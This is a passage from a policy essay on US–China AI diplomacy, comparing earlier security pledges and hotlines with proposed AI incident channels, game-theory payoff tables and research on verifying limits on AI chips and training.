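But the phrase "all lawful purposes" also shows how little the Shenzhen understanding restricts. It is at most a political commitment, so a weapon that violated it would still be lawful. Trump can also withdraw the assurance he gave Xi whenever he likes, whereas Anthropic had asked for a condition of sale, which a company can enforce by going to court or withholding its product.

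## How earlier US–China security agreements fared

Even if a president can withdraw a promise at any time, it is still worth having if governments usually keep such promises. The United States and China have made several since the 1990s, and three resemble the recent steps on AI. In 1998 they pledged not to aim nuclear weapons at each other, in a presidential statement as brief as the one in Lima. In 2015 they promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, which is almost as hard to observe as the use of software in a command post. They have also set up a series of military hotlines, the closest models for the AI incident channel.

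| | Nuclear targeting, 1998 | Hacking, 2015 | Hotlines and maritime talks, since 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific was it? | Very | Fairly, but it depended on the hacker's motive | Specific about equipment and meetings, with no duty to answer |
| What did keeping it cost? | Almost nothing | Foreign designs that Chinese companies wanted | Little, except during a crisis |
| Could anyone check? | No | Partly, by counting break-ins | Yes, since a caller knows whether anyone answered |
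| Was there follow-through? | Nobody outside can know | Probably some, for a year or two | Many meetings, few answered calls |
| Did it survive a change of government? | Yes, in later statements | On paper in 2017; a year later Washington said China had broken it | Yes, with repeated suspensions |

### Missiles aimed at nobody

On 27 June 1998 Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced in Beijing that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons "under their respective control at each other", according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Clinton said this would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*.

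Removing a missile's target coordinates from its computer does nothing to prevent a launch. If a leader ordered an attack because of a false alarm, the crews would load the real targets first. At best, removing the coordinates changes where a missile lands after a malfunction. Critics objected that crews could restore the old targets within minutes and that nobody could verify the change. Satellites cannot see the coordinates, and an inspection would soon be out of date. The same is true of the software behind a nuclear decision.

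China gave up very little by making the pledge. It had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. It kept them unfueled, and most analysts believed it stored the warheads separately, so a sudden accidental launch was already unlikely.

The diplomacy that led to the pledge closely resembled what happened before Lima. Diamond reports that China had resisted the American proposal, insisting on a prior US promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Clinton refused, and Jiang accepted the pledge anyway. Both men had reasons to want a success. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons a month earlier, and Clinton was the first American president to visit China since the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

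Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, thought small commitments could grow. Just after China agreed to study joining an international group that restricts missile exports, he told reporters that the Chinese often "jump across the river in two or three steps" (White House, *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry, National Security Advisor Sandy Berger*, 1998). He was partly right about missile exports. China published its own list of controlled missile technology in 2002 and applied to join the group in 2004, but the members did not admit it.

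The 1998 nuclear pledge led mainly to more statements and did not lead to limits on weapons. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly declared in May 2000 that their nuclear weapons were not targeted at any state, and did so again in January 2022. Less than two months after the second declaration, Russia invaded Ukraine and put its nuclear forces on alert. Official arms control talks between the United States and China remained rare, and China suspended the latest round in July 2024. By then, most estimates put China's nuclear stockpile at more than double its 1998 size.

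At the same summit, China agreed to a procedure for American officials to visit the buyers of advanced US technology and check that the goods were where they should be. Chinese companies wanted these goods and Washington could refuse to sell them, so Beijing had something to gain from letting inspectors in. Clinton had offered China nothing comparable in return for opening its missile sites to inspectors.

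### A promise about hacking

On 25 September 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for economic advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. American officials suspected China of stealing the personnel records of some 22 million people from the US government, but that theft would not have broken the agreement. If contractors did the stealing, either government could also claim that it had not "knowingly" supported them.

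Security companies investigate break-ins, so outsiders had some evidence of what followed. The American security company FireEye published the best-known study, *Redline Drawn*, in 2016, nine months after the agreement. It covered 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. The data began in early 2013 and came from FireEye's own investigations, the networks it guarded for customers and its threat-detection products.

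The groups made 262 successful intrusions in that period, 182 of them against American organizations, according to SecurityWeek. CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say* reported that the monthly count fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years and said China appeared to be keeping its promise.

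The true fall was probably smaller than FireEye's figures showed. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and victims often take months to notice a break-in, so the figures for early 2016 were likely to rise later. Some hackers may also have become better at hiding. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, described a shift by Chinese state hackers towards greater stealth, which it attributed partly to military restructuring and public exposure. But FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the decline.

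The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the agreement caused the decline. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached the agreement, and suggested several other causes.

One possible explanation for the decline in theft was Xi's reorganization of the military. He was bringing scattered hacking units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the theft may have been private business by military hackers, in which case Xi had his own reasons to stop it. This explanation fits a gradual decline that began before the agreement. But the largest change, which put cyber operations under a new Strategic Support Force, came only in December 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

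Public exposure may also have contributed. In February 2013 Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of corporate theft to a single Chinese military unit. But the decline started more than a year later, after Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying had made it harder for Washington to press its complaint.

American penalties match the timing of the agreement better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. Obama authorized sanctions against hackers in April 2015, and newspapers reported that summer that his administration was preparing to use them on Chinese companies. A week before Xi's visit, Obama said the coming measures would show that the United States was not just "mildly upset". Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate, and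 the two presidents announced their agreement at the summit.

The threatened sanctions cannot explain a decline that began in 2014, but they probably explain why Xi made the promise. The promise may then have helped keep the numbers low by giving Chinese officials a reason to restrain hackers they were already trying to control. FireEye's data cannot separate these effects because everything happened within about two years.

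Some of the hackers changed targets. A group called Mirage appeared to have ended a series of attacks on the American energy sector, while researchers saw a surge in spying on Russian agencies and technology companies, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Thirteen of the 72 groups FireEye tracked continued to break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. These cases could have been violations or ordinary spying, because a break-in does not show what the hackers wanted.

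In October 2017, after Obama had left office, officials from both countries said they would continue to carry out the agreement. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors described thefts that began before 2015 and continued until 2018, so at least one group had probably never stopped. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's commitment. Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand also blamed China for the campaign, so the accusation did not come only from the United States, which had a motive to make it during its trade war with China. China denied the accusation.

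The promise therefore restrained behavior for about two years at most. It still did better than the 1998 pledge, because the behavior was measurable and Washington had threatened to punish it.

### Calls that nobody answered

In January 1998 the two countries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks between officers about safety at sea and in the air. Three months later they announced a telephone line between their presidents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists several later links. The two defense ministries agreed on a telephone line in 2008, after years of negotiation, and added video in 2015. A hotline for cybercrime followed in 2016.

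On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held the 24 Americans aboard for 11 days. The Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to speak to Jiang Zemin and failed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

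| Incident | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Clinton calls Jiang | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| Aircraft collision, 2001 | Ambassador calls the Foreign Ministry; Bush calls Jiang | A 12-hour wait; Bush does not get through |
| Seizure of an American underwater drone, 2016 | Radio messages to the Chinese ship | The crew acknowledges them, then ignores them |
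| Chinese fear of an American attack, 2020 | General Mark Milley calls his counterpart | The call goes through |
| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Defense secretary and Milley call their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| Balloon, 2023 | Defense secretary calls his counterpart | The minister declines |

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called China within hours of the balloon shootdown, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). The equipment worked, but China declined to talk. Its Defense Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

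The maritime talks have a mixed record too. China has canceled sessions during political disputes, including the one over Pelosi's visit, and resumed them later. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It reported fewer after the Woodside summit that November. The maritime agreement was in force throughout, so the decline was probably due more to Xi's wish for calmer relations than to the talks.

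### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

American officials see a hotline as a way to limit the damage from an accident. According to experts Freeman and McFarland cite, Chinese leaders fear that it will encourage the behavior that causes accidents, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Beijing wants American military planes and ships to stay away from its coast. If it agrees on rules for close encounters, it seems to accept their right to be there. If it always answers the hotline, American commanders have less reason to worry that a collision might escalate.

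China's silence has some logic. A state that objects to an activity may not want to make it safer, and silence puts pressure on American patrols without the more dangerous steps China's armed forces would otherwise have to take. But it also puts China's own pilots at risk, because they fly in the same airspace. American commanders have kept up the patrols anyway, so the strategy has not achieved its main aim.

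Chinese strategists have other reasons for silence. Some have written that crises are opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick apology by telephone might spoil such an opportunity. Hu Bo of Peking University says the military imbalance makes China less willing to be open than the Soviet Union was. As the weaker side, China may benefit from leaving the United States unsure of what it will do.

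Beijing's internal rules also slow its responses. Lower officials cannot speak for the government, and they risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to Americans on their own. Officials don't want to answer the phone until the top leaders have decided what to say, which can take days. This obstacle matters for AI because a better-designed channel could partly overcome it, though not China's objection to American patrols.

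### The line that Washington and Moscow used

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a message from the Soviet leader could take half a day to reach the White House and be translated into English. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It began as a pair of teleprinters, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Written messages gave each side time to translate accurately and think before replying. Operators tested the line every hour.

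American and Soviet leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier in the Mediterranean. He told Moscow over the hotline that they were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. The two governments used the link dozens of times during the Cold War, according to Freeman and McFarland. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

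No one can know how those crises would have gone without the hotline, and leaders who wanted to avoid a war might have found another way to say so. Still, American and Soviet leaders chose to use it, while China usually hasn't used its own. The two superpowers had just frightened each other badly, each could destroy the other, and neither expected to make the other withdraw its forces by ignoring its messages. China and the United States have never had a comparable nuclear scare. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and keeps its forces highly secret.

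The one clear US–China success fits the same explanation. In 2020 Chinese leaders worried that Trump might start a military crisis before the US election, and Milley called to say that Trump would not. Unofficial contacts had passed the Chinese concern to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what his counterpart needed to hear. In 2023, by contrast, the Americans wanted to explain why they had shot down a Chinese balloon, but Beijing had little use for the explanation.

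The record suggests that China changes its behavior when it expects to lose something by refusing or learn something by responding. It made the hacking promise under threat of sanctions, and Milley's call offered information it wanted. The targeting pledge, which is the closest precedent for the Lima statement, came with neither incentive. Three precedents are too few to establish a rule, particularly since the most successful one started to work before anyone signed it.

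### Lessons for an AI hotline

Lucy Luo of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Hotline. Here's How to Build It.* (2026) that a new hotline should address the shortcomings of earlier ones and adapt to the demands of frontier AI. The record supports both recommendations, but some common proposals would fix shortcomings that did not cause the earlier failures.

Proposals to improve the existing lines usually start with speed and technical knowledge. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which proposed such a channel before the two governments agreed on one, lists gaps in the existing lines' speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Its examples of incidents include criminals stealing an advanced model and a compromised AI system attacking power or water networks in several countries. A vice premier who takes a call about either may not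 know what to ask. But better experts would not have helped in 2001 or 2023, when the Chinese side understood the subject and chose not to talk.

Even if somebody answers a call, expertise will still matter. According to Asia Society, the US government's main model-testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), depends on voluntary agreements with the companies and cannot control the release of a model. Asia Society finds no body in China that is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risks.

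A more serious weakness of phone calls is that a recipient who declines one learns nothing, whereas a written warning would arrive anyway. Christian Ruhl, whose proposal Freeman and McFarland discuss, suggests letting recipients acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official in Beijing could then confirm receipt of a warning, even at night, and leave the reply to the leadership. Acknowledgment would not guarantee action, as the Chinese crew showed in 2016. But an incident warning is useful even without a reply, because the recipient can start protecting its hospitals and banks at once.

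Written messages are also easier to protect against forgery than voice calls. Murphy (2026), in *Lost Signals*, asks whether leaders can still trust hotlines now that new technologies threaten them. AI can imitate a voice well enough to fool a colleague, so a call from "the Treasury secretary" during an AI crisis would deserve some suspicion. Engineers can authenticate a written message with a cryptographic key that both sides exchanged beforehand.

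Regular contact is another popular recommendation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the two governments need a habit of talking. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes an AI dialogue modeled on the maritime talks, with notification procedures, reviews after incidents and routine exchanges about risks. The maritime precedent is not entirely encouraging, since regular meetings are among the first things China suspends when it is angry. China would gain less by suspending a low-profile exchange between technical staff. In the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States did not recognize the Beijing government, the two sides quietly kept up talks between ambassadors through several crises.

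When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of unexpected model behavior, according to an Axios report cited in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026). Most would be too minor for a real warning, but officials could practice by exchanging short reports about a few that the companies had already made public. They would find out whether the messages arrived, whether the translations made sense and how long a reply took, without revealing anything new.

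The actual channel may have none of these features. Prescott suggests that it could be little more than an agreement between Bessent and He Lifeng to take each other's calls. An arrangement between two senior men who know each other would have one advantage, because He Lifeng has enough authority to talk without waiting for a committee. But it would depend on both of them staying in office, and He Lifeng, who is 71, may retire after the Communist Party's congress in 2027.

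Chinese officials might also raise the seatbelt objection again, on the grounds that an incident channel lets American companies take risks with powerful models and then apologize for the consequences. The objection is weaker for AI than it was at sea, since a warning about a runaway model would help China defend itself, much as Milley's call helped it judge American intentions.

Past hotlines offer much less guidance on whether a government will report its own accidents. In most of the failures between Washington and Beijing, Chinese officials would not answer American calls, but the AI channel also depends on governments being willing to make embarrassing calls. The US–Soviet hotline had existed for 23 years when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, yet Moscow announced the accident only after Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. In response, governments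 adopted a convention that September requiring states to report civilian nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbors, but it lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

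## What a broader agreement on AI would require

The Geneva talks, the UN resolutions, the Lima statement, the incident channel and the reported Shenzhen understanding all left both governments free to build whatever AI they like. Broader agreements would take away some of that freedom. The easiest to reach would be agreements to share testing methods and report incidents. Joint measures against misuse by terrorists and criminals would be harder, and limits on developing the most capable models much harder still.

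| | Shared tests and incident reports | Joint measures against misuse | Limits on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | Some secrecy, and some pride after an accident | Freedom to let companies release models without safeguards | The chance of a large lead in AI |
| What cheating gains | The other side's methods for nothing; no embarrassment | Customers who want fewer restrictions | Possibly a lead that the other side can never close |
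| How cheating could come to light | Leaks, or victims who notice an accident | Tests of models on public release; thefts that expose poor security | Sensors in known data centers; spies and informants for hidden ones |

### Sharing tests and incident reports

Singer wants the two governments to start by sharing methods for testing models for extreme risks, such as how to organize a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They would keep some things private, such as the prompts they use to extract sensitive data and specialist knowledge in fields like biology. China would also have methods to share, because Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

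If one government withheld its best testing methods, the other would suffer little harm because it would still have its own tests. Failing to disclose a dangerous accident could do much more damage, but it would also gain the government little except privacy.

Checking the other side's claims would be easier for Americans. Almost all Chinese models are open source, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so American testers can download and test them. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, so Beijing would have to take more on trust. In July 2026 Washington was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

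### Keeping dangerous AI from third parties

Under an agreement on misuse, both governments might require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, to make the model refuse such requests, and to protect it from theft. Neither government would gain if a terrorist group carried out such an attack. Tech Policy Press cites an estimate that a cyberattack that shut down much of China's manufacturing would have global effects similar to the COVID pandemic's.

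*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

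Open models are the main obstacle to a broader agreement. Once a company has published a model, users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Tech Policy Press reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to abandon open models as an attempt to hold back its companies. Washington would also be asking China to give up something the US AI Action Plan encourages. A requirement to test open models before release would be easier for both governments to accept, and outsiders could repeat the tests afterward.

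An agreement like this would leave each government's own cyber weapons alone, which makes it cheaper to sign and also limits what it achieves.

### Two payoff tables

A limit on development is harder because of what each side could gain by breaking it. Each cell in the tables below gives the result for the United States, then for China. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

The nuclear promise:

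| | China keeps humans in charge | China lets a machine decide |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps humans in charge | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| US lets a machine decide | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps humans in charge, the United States gets 4 by doing the same and 3 by handing the decision to a machine. If China automates, the United States gets 2 by keeping humans in charge and 1 by automating too. It does better with humans either way, and so does China. Neither needs a promise from the other, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander say that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. (A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might fill in the table differently.)

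A limit on AI development:

| | China keeps the limit | China secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US secretly breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would rather keep the limit together, for a payoff of 3 each, than race, for a payoff of 2 each. But each does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. If China keeps it, the United States gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If China breaks it, the United States gets 2 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. Both therefore break it and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies and reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

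Verification can change the result. Suppose that inspectors catch a secret violation with probability $p$, before the cheater has gained anything, and that the two countries then race openly and get 2 each. A state that breaks the limit while the other keeps it can expect

$$4(1-p) + 2p = 4 - 2p$$

Keeping the limit is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of detection is above 50%. At 90%, the expected value of cheating is only 2.2.

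But a government that is sure its rival will cheat should still cheat. With a 90% chance of cheating being detected, it would get 1.9 by keeping the limit and 2 by breaking it. Verification makes restraint sensible only for a government that expects its rival to show restraint too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

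A shared belief that the race itself is dangerous could have a similar or stronger effect. Suppose both governments think a race could end in a disaster that would hurt them equally, and each counts this risk as a loss of 2 points. The next table shows one government's results.

| | Both keep the limit | Only the rival breaks it | Only this government breaks it | Both break it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
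| No verification, no fear of disaster | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Break it |
| 90% chance of detection | 3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2 | Do what the rival does |
| Danger is the same with one racer or two | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| Each racer adds to the danger | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 | Keep it |

A government whose rival is already racing has no reason to hold back if a single racer is enough to cause the disaster. If a second racer adds as much danger as the first, each government should keep the limit whatever the other does, as in the nuclear table. The real situation is probably somewhere in between, because two hurried programs would take more risks than one, but one could be enough to cause the disaster.

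Both governments would have to share this belief, but the Americans seemed more worried than the Chinese in Geneva, and Xi seemed more worried than Trump in Shenzhen. Developers have moved further toward a shared belief. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that racing ahead "at all costs" seemed "absurd" once one understood the stakes. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that month that development needs to slow down. But the presidents' beliefs would decide whether there is a treaty, and *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) describes both leaders as seemingly uninterested in a slowdown and perhaps even hostile to it.

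### How much a statement like Lima's should change a forecast

Because the nuclear promise was in each side's interest anyway, two governments might well make it even if they could never agree on anything harder. Suppose that before Lima a reader put the chance that wide coordination on AI is feasible at 20%. Suppose also that a statement like Lima's is 80% likely if wide coordination is feasible and 60% likely if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives the new estimate:

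$$P(\text{feasible} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.16}{0.64} = 0.25$$

The estimate rises only from 20% to 25% because the update depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 80 to 60. Even a very surprising statement should barely change a reader's mind if it was almost equally surprising in both cases.

The Bletchley Declaration, the UN resolutions, Lima and Shenzhen are far from independent evidence, because a wish to look responsible without giving up much could explain all of them. Four independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise a probability of 20% to 44%, so these four should raise it by less.

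Costlier acts would tell an observer more. The likelihoods in this table are also only illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood if wide coordination is feasible | Likelihood if it is not | A 20% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement like Lima's | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| A government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing accident of its own | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Each side lets the other put sensors in one of its AI data centers | 30% | 3% | 71% |
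| Five years pass without a single warning through the channel | 30% | 70% | 10% |

The sensors would be strong evidence because a government that had already decided to cheat would have little reason to allow them. Evidence can also lower the estimate, as an unused channel would unless there had been nothing to report.

### Watching the chips

A limit on AI development would be easier to verify than the Lima promise in one respect. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, while engineers can replace the software behind a nuclear decision the day after an inspection. The 2015 promise on hacking had some effect partly because security companies could count break-ins.

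*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, checking that a state uses its declared chips as it claims and checking that it is not using undeclared chips for something else. The paper proposes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be enough alone. One layer is security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, with network taps copying the data that passes between chips and sensors measuring things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

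Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies, and that states could probably get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but they might fail if only a few loyal employees knew about a violation.

Researchers have made some progress since. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of an Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software learned the pattern of permitted work from these recordings and flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip was secretly switching between permitted work and training. The result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a small model, and Kimpson did not test a cheater who adapts to the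 detector. Worryingly, if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording permitted work, the software can learn to ignore training, without any sign that something is wrong.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only an outline of a network tap that both sides could trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and hardware off-switches, still need research and development. Chips that can run finished models but not train new ones would make inspection simpler. Manufacturers would have to design new chips for this, because engineers could probably adapt many of today's specialized chips for training (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2025).

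### Finding the chips nobody declared

Sensors are no use in a data center that inspectors don't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this the weakest point of any agreement that relies on controlling chips. They measure data centers by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100 chips | What an outsider could see |
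|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the size of the building; satellites can mostly find it |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

These estimates assume that no state is trying to hide its chips. If one did, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Sales records help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace most of the rest, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them.

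The most detailed proposal for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would forbid any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and any group of more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical speed, would exceed the training limit in about three days. Satellites could not reliably find even sites hundreds of times larger than the 16-chip limit, so the agreement would depend heavily on sales records, informants and spies.

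Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after someone detected a violation. The last gap affects the payoff table, because 90% detection deters nobody if the other side finds out too late or does nothing.

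Limits on chips would not be enough, since better methods let developers train a stronger model with the same computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore asks how states could verify a ban on some kinds of research. Developers had tested about half of the methods behind two leading open models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for anyone to find reliably. Proving that a method works at full scale usually takes many more chips, which gives inspectors another chance to detect the research.

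Scher lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, automated reviews of computer code, and inspectors stationed in companies. Some are not ready, and Scher warns that some might prove undesirable. The checks on people would also lose value as AI systems do more of the research, because an AI system can be copied onto any suitable computer and is therefore easier to hide than a thousand scientists.

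### What rivals could study together

The two countries would have to trust the same sensors, which is a reason to develop them together. Bucknall and colleagues ask in which areas of AI safety rival countries could share research without helping each other build dangerous systems, revealing secrets or creating opportunities for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Measuring the computing power behind a training run | Exposing details of chips; a hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
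| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bending the standards to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | Using it to build stronger models; tampering |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Revealing methods that bring out a model's full abilities |

They consider verification methods and protocols the easier areas. Research on verification rarely makes a model more capable, and a protocol can record what both sides already know. Publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the risk of one side planting a weakness.

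Bucknall and colleagues say that their list of areas is incomplete and that they did not study how much good cooperation in each would do, so cooperation in an easy area might turn out to be useless. They also overstate what the two governments have already done by describing the Lima statement as an agreement to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The paper may therefore not be reliable evidence of how far cooperation has come.

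Washington and Moscow tried this approach in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, which helped them complete agreements on nuclear testing. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs for AI. A natural first step would be for the United States and China to exchange sensors at one older data center in each country.

### Those who distrust the talks

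An American who sees AI as a race worth winning would dispute the numbers in the development table. If a secret breakthrough were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch violations almost 90% of the time to make compliance the better choice. No existing technology comes close to guaranteeing that detection rate. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva and was working for Anthropic by December 2025, told the Senate that month that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra 2025).

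Six months later Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development, The Irish Times (2026) reported. These positions are compatible, because a country with a large lead can slow down a little without losing it, and might negotiate from a stronger position. But a Chinese reader could easily see them as two parts of one plan to keep China behind. A commentary from Fudan University accepts that a pause would need both countries and effective verification, but it also discusses the proposal as part of Anthropic's "long-term positioning".

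The Chinese suspicion that arms talks helped bring down the Soviet Union also comes up in conversation. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls remarking in Beijing that the two Cold War superpowers needed more than ten years after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. A Chinese counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for Moscow. The Soviet Union collapsed mainly for other reasons, but negotiators would still have to deal with this view.

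### Narrow deals or a halt

Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to avoid limits on development. Singer considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer the approach that Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country adopts the safeguards it finds useful, whatever the other does. This avoids a prisoner's dilemma because neither country would gain by abandoning its safeguards. The approach probably suits testing and protection against misuse, but it offers no way to stop a race that both sides would prefer to end.

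McGuire is more suspicious of China than MacCarthy and Schonander are, but he would seek a more ambitious agreement. He has written that one goal should be safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest constraints on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the dialogue into an arms control negotiation before the two sides had any trust to build on.

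Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that narrow deals don't address the main danger. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. Their proposed agreement would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

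They acknowledge that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist. Some political will may be forming, however. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. An October poll found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). But people who dislike the pace of AI because of jobs or electricity prices may still not want Chinese inspectors in American data centers. A lot of money is also at stake. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

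### Safety in return for access

Chinese officials and scholars often tie safety to access to technology, as the officials in Geneva did. Their argument is stronger than it may sound to Americans. A halt that kept the controls would freeze China in second place. A Chinese bank that cannot use Mythos to find its weaknesses may also doubt that Washington's main concern is everyone's security.

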